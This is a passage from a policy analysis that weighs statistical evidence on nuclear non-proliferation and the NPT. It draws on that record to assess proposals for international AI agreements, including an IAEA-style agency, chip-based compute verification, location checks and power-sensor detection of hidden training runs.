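| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25 per cent |
| At least one power reactor running | 592 | 0.17 per cent |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20 per cent |
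| At least one running or under construction | 780 | 0.51 per cent |

Countries with working reactors were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme than countries without them. But countries with reactors either working or under construction were more than twice as likely to start one as countries with neither. If reactors made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten.

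These percentages come from only about 15 new weapons programmes. One of them, Argentina's, began in a country with a working power reactor. If there had been two, the rate for such countries would have been 0.34 per cent, and they would have looked more likely than other countries to start a weapons programme.

Miller then estimated nine statistical models, using three measures of nuclear power and three sets of controls. In seven of them, nuclear power was associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons, but none of the nine estimates was clearly different from zero. In one model that controlled for wealth and industry, countries with a reactor running or under construction had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

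He also compared the 17 countries that have sought weapons since 1954. Four of the nine with nuclear power succeeded (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without it (37.5 per cent). North Korea is hard to classify because construction of its power reactors began in 2002 and stopped a year later. Moving it to the group with nuclear power would change the success rates to 50 and 29 per cent.

Miller acknowledges that such rare events limit what his tests can detect. The tests make a very large effect of nuclear power unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

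Miller suggests that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. A country with a power programme buys from foreign companies, has visible plants and usually accepts inspectors, so others are more likely to notice military work. It also has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type.

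If he is right, some of the restraint comes from the conditions that suppliers attached to their help. The same reactors might have been more dangerous without those conditions.

### Estimating the effect of the NPT

Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted thirteen statistical studies that had tested whether NPT membership was associated with less proliferation. Six found that it was, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. The count appears in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

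Fuhrmann and Lupu's 2016 study tried to account for the fact that governments choose whether to join the treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in a given year, then paired members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join and were similar in other ways. They put the yearly chance of seeking nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, a reduction of 83 per cent. These rates are not comparable with Miller's, because he counted only the start of a programme and did not use a matched sample.

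CSIS calls this the most credible statistical estimate so far, but doubts that anyone can fully isolate the treaty's effect. The matching works only if the researchers can measure how much each government wanted a bomb, and a government that wants one has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a smaller one could still have made the treaty look more effective than it was.

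### Why the studies disagree

Suppose ten of 100 countries want a bomb. The other 90 join a treaty, the ten stay out, and five of those ten build weapons. Half of the non-members then have a bomb and none of the members do, even if the treaty changed nobody's behaviour.

Now suppose the same ten countries ask for nuclear help, along with 30 that only want electricity. Five of the 40 recipients build weapons, and none of the 60 other countries do. Help appears to cause proliferation, even if all five could have built weapons without it.

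The error can also be in the opposite direction. Suppliers may refuse to help countries they distrust, which would make help look safer than it is. Allies may push a reluctant government into the NPT, and if it then behaves badly, the treaty will look weaker than it is. Researchers can't tell which error is larger without knowing what governments privately wanted.

The studies also measure different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. His study would count such a country as having received help, but Miller's would not count it as having nuclear power, so both could be right. Kroenig was among the researchers who replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), and Miller cites Kroenig's book among the studies that often found the link between nuclear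 power and weapons to be weak.

There are also very few cases, and most programmes began in secret. Researchers disagree about when some started and whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. In Miller's simplest model, countries with a reactor running or under construction had about 2.7 times the odds of starting a weapons programme. Excluding Iran, whose power programme was dormant when its weapons work began, lowers the figure to about 2.1.

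The evidence that enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs helped spread weapons is the most convincing, because it fits what is known about particular countries. Israel had French reprocessing technology and Pakistan had stolen centrifuge designs. The evidence that ordinary power reactors helped spread weapons is much weaker.

### Alliances, pressure, cost and domestic politics

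Four of the five countries that abstained after 1963 were American allies. American intelligence agencies thought at the time that West German interest in a bomb would rise if Germans began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. The alliance probably mattered more to these countries than the NPT, because it gave them some of the protection they might otherwise have wanted from a bomb.

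The United States also pressed its friends. In the 1970s it wholly or partly succeeded in blocking sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in tightening the safeguards on them. The Soviet Union used its control of reactor fuel in a similar way. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, so they were easier to persuade than Pakistan, which went on to build a bomb.

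Cost was less of an obstacle. The 1963 estimate was that a minimal programme would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, and $20 million to $30 million a year afterwards. France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes. Most countries could therefore afford a few bombs but not a large arsenal. North Korea later showed that even a very poor country could build a few if its government cared enough.

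Domestic politics could push countries toward nuclear weapons or away from them. In 1963 American analysts thought political and psychological barriers to a bomb were still strong in India, but those barriers did not last. In Argentina and Brazil, civilian governments replaced military ones in the 1980s and wound down their nuclear rivalry. The two countries set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, several years before either joined the NPT. Inspection helped them trust each other, but both had already decided against an arms race.

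### How much inspection and promises contributed

In early 1965 an American government committee warned that other countries were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race (U.S. State Department, *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*). The race continued for another two decades, and most other countries still abstained. The committee's other main judgement, that a major American effort could stop or slow the spread of the bomb, has held up better.

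The NPT made that effort easier. American diplomats could ask a government to keep its promise, which was less insulting than telling it to give up a right that others kept. The treaty also reassured neighbours and gave domestic opponents of a bomb an argument. American analysts had predicted in 1963 that such an agreement would strengthen these opponents and restrain even some countries that refused to sign.

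Supporters of the treaty also cite its record. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. This record is impressive, but North Korea made its first plutonium as a member, and Iraq, Libya and Syria also sought weapons as members, by Miller's definition. A war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States.

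The treaty and its inspectors therefore probably deserve a substantial share of the credit for keeping undecided countries from starting weapons programmes and for making it harder to turn civilian plants to military use. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate of 83 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low, because governments that secretly wanted a bomb had more reason to stay out of the treaty. When a government was determined to get a bomb, its promise not to build one did little to stop it, and the outcome depended mainly on what other countries were prepared to do.

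## Choosing a nuclear precedent for an AI agreement

People have proposed AI versions of most of the main nuclear schemes, including some that failed. In the best-known proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI co-founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". They used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems far more capable than people.

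*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the first years of atomic energy, when scientists could see the danger and governments had few rules for it. Others examine rivalry between states or propose international institutions. A newer group looks at how national regulators license nuclear plants, assign liability and investigate accidents. Hatz searched only for works in English and left out those that did not discuss a nuclear case in any detail, so the review offers little on Russian and Chinese thinking or on critics who dismiss the comparison outright.

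Many critics say AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that nuclear history can still supply useful concepts, show what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but a government drafting a treaty also needs to know which arrangement to copy.

| AI proposal | Nuclear model | What it copies | What it changes |
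|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | IAEA | International inspectors check national programmes | Inspectors track computing power and test AI systems; the agency can also restrict their use |
| International ownership | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | One international body does the dangerous work | The body controls computing power instead of mines and reactors |
| Benefits for restraint | Atoms for Peace and the NPT | Countries that accept the rules get help with the technology | The leading countries also have to regulate their own companies |
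| Prohibition | The NPT's ban on new nuclear-armed states | A treaty forbids making something, whatever its purpose | The ban covers every country and something nobody has yet built |
| Mutual openness | Open Skies, hotlines and missile-base inspections | Rivals tell each other more about what they are doing | Private companies have to open up too |

### An inspection agency

Altman and colleagues wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and test systems against safety standards. It could also limit how widely companies released their systems and set security requirements for them. Companies would first adopt some of these rules voluntarily, and national governments would then impose them.

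The IAEA does not have most of these powers. It cannot close a reactor or stop a company from selling fuel. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that it can respond to a breach only by informing its members and the Security Council. The agency that OpenAI's founders described would be closer to a national nuclear regulator, which can refuse a licence or shut a plant down. But an international agency would not have the courts and police that back up a national regulator, so it would depend on governments, as the IAEA does in Iran.

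The most serious objection is that AI inspectors would have no material comparable to plutonium to weigh. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely. He noted that governments may keep their most advanced work secret, and that AI has a huge number of users, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems.

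Some researchers reply that inspectors could concentrate on chips. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that this could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments developed the methods and institutions in advance. Girish Sastry and co-authors made a similar case in 2024, pointing out that advanced chips are physical objects with a highly concentrated supply chain. But chips are not radioactive, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden uranium.

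Baker's condition may be hard to meet in time. The IAEA had no working safeguards system for its first few years, even though the physics of uranium was not changing. An AI agency would have to write rules for systems that might be obsolete before its inspectors were trained. Several authors in Hatz's review therefore expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead of a single agency.

### International ownership and the fear of lock-in

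In 2024 Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. According to Hatz, they acknowledge that such control would greatly limit national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may need a solution on that scale.

The 1946 plan would have banned any dangerous plant outside the authority's control, and a similar rule would suit AI well. If only an international body could train the most powerful AI systems, any other project of that size would be a violation. Inspectors would not have to work out the owner's intentions, which are very hard to tell from a building full of computers.

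The 1946 plan's main protection was the long delay between seizing a plant and having a useful arsenal. This protection would be much weaker for AI, because a trained system is stored as a set of numbers, called weights, that can be copied. A government that stole a copy could start using it as soon as it had enough chips, and the international authority might not notice the theft. Supporters of such an authority could reply that one heavily guarded project is easier to protect than several competing ones. That may be true, but anyone who gained control of the authority would have a dangerous amount of power.

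Emery-Xu and his co-authors also describe a less drastic arrangement called "NPT+". A limited number of countries would have advanced AI, under agreed rules for its use, and would share the benefits with others. They recognise that the arrangement could deepen the divide between countries with the technology and those without it, which is also a common complaint about the NPT.

According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and co-authors at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in a 2025 study that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. They warn that rivals are unlikely to consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead.

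This is too simple as history, since Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb under any plan. It is still a good warning, although the NPT shows its limits. The NPT also preserved the lead of five countries, yet nearly every other country joined. Many of them got security or technology in return, and the two superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other's weapons. According to the RAND paper, this mutual vulnerability made the NPT possible, and a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. Countries far behind in AI might accept an unequal treaty if it gave them enough, but China, as the main American rival, has much less reason to.

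### Benefits in return for restraint

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", published in 2024, takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Hatz lists its three commitments: members would regulate the development of the most capable AI systems at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. Eisenhower did not ask the United States to regulate itself in this way, and his programme had no common policy for cutting off outsiders. The supply restrictions look more like those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

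One objection to sharing AI is that the supplier may be unable to take back what it has shared. Canada could not take back the CIRUS reactor it had supplied to India, and the United States might be unable to recover chips it had sold. A company can avoid this problem by letting foreign customers use an AI system over the internet, without giving them the chips or the weights, and cutting off any customer who breaks the rules. This is safer for the supplier but worse for the customer, who remains dependent on the supplier's government. Ukraine had this problem in 2025, when it briefly lost access to American satellite images.

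China is likely to object to the supply restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, it already argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it sees many American controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. An offer to relax those controls might give China a reason to negotiate. But if the United States and its allies wrote the rules first and then invited China to join, China would probably see Chip for Peace much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan.

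### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Other campaigners want governments to be able to halt large AI projects by controlling computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "pause button". It treats the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents because both combine legal duties with international inspection.

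A ban on superintelligence, like the NPT, would avoid arguments about peaceful purposes. But governments in 1968 knew what a nuclear explosion was, while governments today have no agreed test for superintelligence, and a company might not know it had built such a system until it had finished. A workable ban would therefore have to limit something easier to measure, such as computing power, and that limit would only roughly match the danger.

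Kozyulin called verification of a complete ban practically impossible. Altman and colleagues also opposed trying to stop superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail because superintelligence costs less to build every year and more groups are trying to build it. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the inspection agency that OpenAI's founders proposed. If inspectors could find every project above a certain size, they could report a banned project as easily as a badly run one. If dangerous systems became cheap enough for anyone to build in secret, the agency would fail for the same reason as the ban.

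The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of agreeing to a ban without a formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposal for verification, partly to protect commercial secrets, and AI companies would probably object for the same reason. Supporters of a pause can reply that the largest AI projects need enormous numbers of chips, so governments could at least slow them down. This is a good argument for limiting those projects, but it does not show that a permanent ban would hold.

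### Incident channels and embedded evaluators

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in unofficial US-China talks on AI that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking those command systems by itself. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same term for very different practices.

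These measures have little in common with the IAEA's safeguards, because they do not require anyone to count chips or inspect a laboratory, although The Straits Times described them as "nuclear-style safeguards". The closest precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. Jiang proposed a similar military line for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software responded to suspicious activity and the other country mistook this for an attack, the first government could use the line to explain that the response was an accident or that it was still investigating.

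A hotline works only if somebody answers. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She expects Chinese officers to wait for a decision from the top leadership, which could take days. An exchange of automated cyberattacks might be over in minutes. China's leaders could authorise officers in advance to pass on basic facts, but the leaders would have to delegate more than they usually do.

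Promises about military AI are also weak because outsiders can rarely check them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* compares them to a 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets for their companies by hacking. That pledge depended on each side's intent, and neither trusted the other to judge that intent. ChinaTalk recommends starting with one or two manageable subjects. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) is more hopeful, and says "mutual interest, not mutual trust" kept the unofficial talks going, because both countries fear unintended escalation.

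AI companies have begun to offer a different kind of openness. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development within the industry, and seeking global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first of these and that Altman had promised OpenAI would match it.

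The nearest nuclear equivalent to evaluators invited by an AI company is the permanent American team outside the missile factory at Votkinsk. Those inspectors worked for a rival government and had a treaty right to be there. The company can usually choose its evaluators and may be able to withdraw the invitation. They might still find dangers the company missed, but a foreign government has little reason to rely on them unless it has some say in who they are and what they can report.

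Another form of openness is to share safety technology. In a 2024 study that Hatz summarises, Jeffrey Ding examined American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. He found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical contact and a good deal of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information. AI companies could probably exchange general testing methods fairly easily, but explaining how they protect a particular system would be riskier.

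### How AI differs from nuclear technology

The leading role of private companies in AI most weakens the case for international ownership, because governments would have to take over businesses worth hundreds of billions of dollars or compensate their shareholders. It also weakens the case for a treaty modelled on New START. Under New START, two governments disclosed weapons they owned, whereas a government may not know everything its AI companies are doing. The IAEA model is less affected, because companies already own many of the plants its inspectors visit.

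AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. A single AI system might help a hospital write software and help a criminal attack the hospital's network. This makes it harder to separate safe activities from dangerous ones, which both international ownership and prohibition require. It also makes a promise of peaceful use even vaguer than the one India gave Canada. Hatz cites a 2024 study in which Alan Hickey concludes from the INF Treaty that verification is easier when permitted and restricted systems are technically distinguishable. Range and size made the difference fairly clear for missiles, but AI developers would have to create such a difference deliberately.

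The IAEA's accounting methods are the precedent most weakened by the fact that AI systems can be copied. Taking 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short, but copying an AI system leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. The thief can also make more copies, which is impossible with plutonium. Inspectors could still count chips, but a count would not show which systems were running on them. Copying would also undermine the supply restrictions in Chips for Peace if a member released its model weights to the public. It has much less effect on a hotline, which a government could use to warn another that a system had been stolen.

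Governments and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. In 1946 they argued about who should control the atomic bomb, but they knew it could destroy a city. Disagreement about AI's dangers is the biggest problem for prohibition and international ownership, which ask governments to give up something valuable because of a danger they may not believe in. Offering benefits can attract a sceptical government. An incident channel requires even less agreement, since a government only has to believe that AI might malfunction and that a rival might misinterpret the malfunction.

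AI has not had an event like Hiroshima. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* goes further and predicts that there will be no "Trinity Moment", a reference to the first atomic test, to focus minds in Washington and Beijing. That seems too confident, because a serious accident could have the same effect. The response to Hiroshima was also much less unified than some writers in Hatz's review suggest when they contrast it with today's arguments about AI. Most Americans opposed sharing the bomb's secrets, and Stalin sped up his own programme.

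Hiroshima made radical plans respectable for a few years, but international ownership of atomic energy still failed. International ownership of AI would face even worse odds without a comparable shock. The NPT depended less on Hiroshima than on the Cuban missile crisis, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, so a frightening near miss might be enough to start negotiations on a more limited AI agreement.

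### AI diplomacy in late 2026

The United Nations has chosen to begin with an advisory body. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel can assess evidence but cannot inspect anyone, so its role is closer to that of the UNAEC's technical committee in 1946 than to the IAEA's. At the General Assembly in September 2026, several leaders called for countries to coordinate and control the pace of AI development. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions.

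The United States and China have made more progress with each other. Their presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (CISS, Tsinghua University, 2026). They met again in Washington in September, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both countries' accounts of that meeting. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account said that the countries could continue their dialogue and that AI must stay under human control. Because the arrangements limit neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement, Lonergan calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental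 conflict.

American experts disagree about how much further the talks should go. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as cyber operations and the theft of AI systems. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers even Triolo's proposal too ambitious for the next phase.

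Both governments have reasons to keep the talks modest. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, and its disarmament ambassador said in June that weapons should remain under human control. Yet neither country joined a declaration on responsible military use of AI at an international summit, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. At the same summit, a Chinese arms control official urged countries to give up their obsession with absolute military advantage.

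The main recent step in the United States is a voluntary White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It has no formal means of enforcement. Two weeks later, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to enforce safety standards, along with rules for containing AI systems and a register of incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who has long been sceptical of warnings about superintelligence, did not sign it.

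In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argue that earlier successes with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases should encourage governments to attempt more. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more cautious. It expresses doubt that the treaties of the superpower era can be rebuilt now that the United States, Russia and China are all major nuclear rivals, and suggests looking for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap.

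That is probably the most promising place to start, because both governments already accept that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the American account of the September summit, the two governments were to hold another exchange by November, and Brookings scheduled a public discussion for 23 November titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* The 1963 hotline came five years before the NPT, so a modest beginning does not rule out a larger agreement. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline just after coming close to nuclear war.

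## Checking compliance with an AI agreement

An agreement that limited the training of AI systems would need a way to check that its members were complying. Whether an international agency or rival governments did the checking, they would need something to count. IAEA inspectors count fissile material because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it. Most proposals for AI involve counting compute.

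### Why compute

To train an AI model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts its weights. This takes people, data, algorithms, electricity and chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus on chips partly because other inputs are harder to monitor. Every industry uses electricity, and stored data and algorithms take up very little space. But the largest AI projects need thousands of expensive, specialised chips for months at a time.

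Very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. An agreement could therefore track new chips from the factory onwards or, in the worst case, halt production. The planners of 1946 wrongly relied on uranium staying scarce. Chip production could also spread to more companies, though building an advanced chip factory is much harder than opening a mine.

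Compute is a less stable measure of danger than plutonium. The IAEA can leave its significant quantities unchanged for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. Experts also disagree about where to set a compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

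Chip counts also can't show who has a copy of a finished model. Inspectors might notice a copy that serves millions of users, because that takes a lot of chips, but a small group could use one with far fewer.

### Baker's study of nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well verification worked for non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems missed serious violations, including in Iraq, where IAEA inspectors missed them before 1991.

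Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems governments had already managed in nuclear arms control. Researchers would first have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. He also recommended starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly after a scare. Both the IAEA's safeguards and the superpowers' missile inspections began with a narrow scope. He roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

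This reading of the nuclear record is somewhat generous. The strongest non-proliferation system includes the Additional Protocol, which governments can refuse or, as Iran did, stop applying. Baker also acknowledges that governments currently care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, so they may tolerate less inspection.

The 2025 study by Baker and colleagues divides checking compliance into four questions: whether developers did the work they declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre. A government that wants to cheat can exploit whichever question the system answers least reliably, so answering the other three well adds little protection.

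A working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed describes six largely separate sources of evidence that inspectors could use: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use and the like, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sources that rely on people could be ready fairly soon. The technical ones need much more research, and until that is done, according to the paper, states could probably get round them.

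A later paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), supports this mixed picture. It rated 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that those a treaty would need most were the least developed. The table compares the main steps of nuclear safeguards with their proposed AI equivalents.

| Step | Nuclear counterpart | AI method | Readiness in 2025 and 2026 |
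|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Initial list of material and plant designs | Register of chips and data centres | Feasible soon |
| Count them | Weighing, seals and random checks | Serial-number checks and remote location checks | Inspections possible now; remote checks in early commercial use |
| Check what they run | Material accounts and cameras | Power sensors, repeating declared work, meters inside chips | Sensors tested on single chips; meters years away |
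| Look for undeclared sites | Satellite images, swipe samples and intelligence | Satellite images, electricity and sales records, whistleblowers | Useful now for large sites, weak for small ones |
| Protect secrets | Covers over warheads and limits on access | Coded records and secure computers | Designs and small pilots |

### Declaring and counting chips

Each government would start by declaring its large data centres and the chips in them. Some would worry about giving rivals a list of targets. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and that nearly every country has disclosed its civilian nuclear sites. But Iran's experience since 2025 may make governments less willing to make such disclosures.

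Inspectors would then check that the declared chips were where they were supposed to be. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip introduced in 2022, can deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. The smallest banned run would therefore take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips. Now suppose a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 29,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose one declared chip at random, there is a 97.1 per cent chance that it is still in place. If they choose *n* chips, the chance that all of them are in place is about:

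0.971ⁿ

By checking about 102 of the million chips, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

Inspectors can check so few chips because so many are missing. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a banned run would need only 290 chips for 100 days, and inspectors would have to check about 10,300 to have the same chance of finding one missing.

The calculation doesn't cover undeclared chips, because inspectors choose their sample from the government's own list. If the government had left 29,000 chips off that list, inspectors could check all one million declared chips and find every one in place. IAEA inspectors had the same problem at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

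*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates visits to data centres as an established and highly effective but costly way to count chips. Video inspections are cheaper but less reliable. Even during visits, inspectors have to guard against deception. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China, which they say involved misleading inspectors about which equipment was on site.

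A newer method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rated this method as highly feasible within two to four years. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald included it among methods that could be in use in about a year.

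Chip tracking is now getting its first large trial under American export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors.

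Congress may go further with the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed.

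The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

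Nvidia's own tool makes the association's doubts less convincing. But an export control only has to satisfy the American government. China would have little reason to trust a tracker that an American company designed and operated, so a treaty would need one that both governments could examine.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip's location does not show who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres over the internet, according to The Standard. Inspectors would also need to know what work the chips were doing.

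One method, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, resembles the way a plutonium plant accounts for its material. The operator declares all the work its chips have done. Inspectors use sensors to estimate the total amount of computing, then check whether the declared work adds up to it.

This has the same weakness as accounting for plutonium at Rokkasho. A million chips running for 100 days provide 100 million chip-days, and the banned run in the example needs 2.9 million of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate has a standard error of 1 per cent, or a million chip-days. The missing amount would have to be about 3.3 million chip-days for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. To detect the banned run that reliably, they would have to reduce the error to just under 0.9 per cent.

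They could also monitor individual chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained AI models, ran finished models or did other computing. Their software told these three kinds of work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even with models it had not analysed before. It recognised training mainly by a brief dip in the chip's power use when the chip updates the model's weights. When the researchers disguised the training, the software still detected nearly all of it in most tests. It did much worse against one disguise until they added another check.

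*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the newest prototype, which needs no examples of banned work. Kimpson recorded the electrical current a chip drew while idle or doing permitted work, then flagged any readings that looked different. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

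Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's AI model was tiny by current standards. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to the detector. The system also needs a complete and honest recording of permitted work to compare against.

False alarms could be another problem at scale. If each of 29,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 3,300 an hour. They could ignore most of these by responding only when many chips changed at once, as would happen in a large training run. The 8.8-hour figure is based on a single false alarm, which is too few to give a reliable rate.

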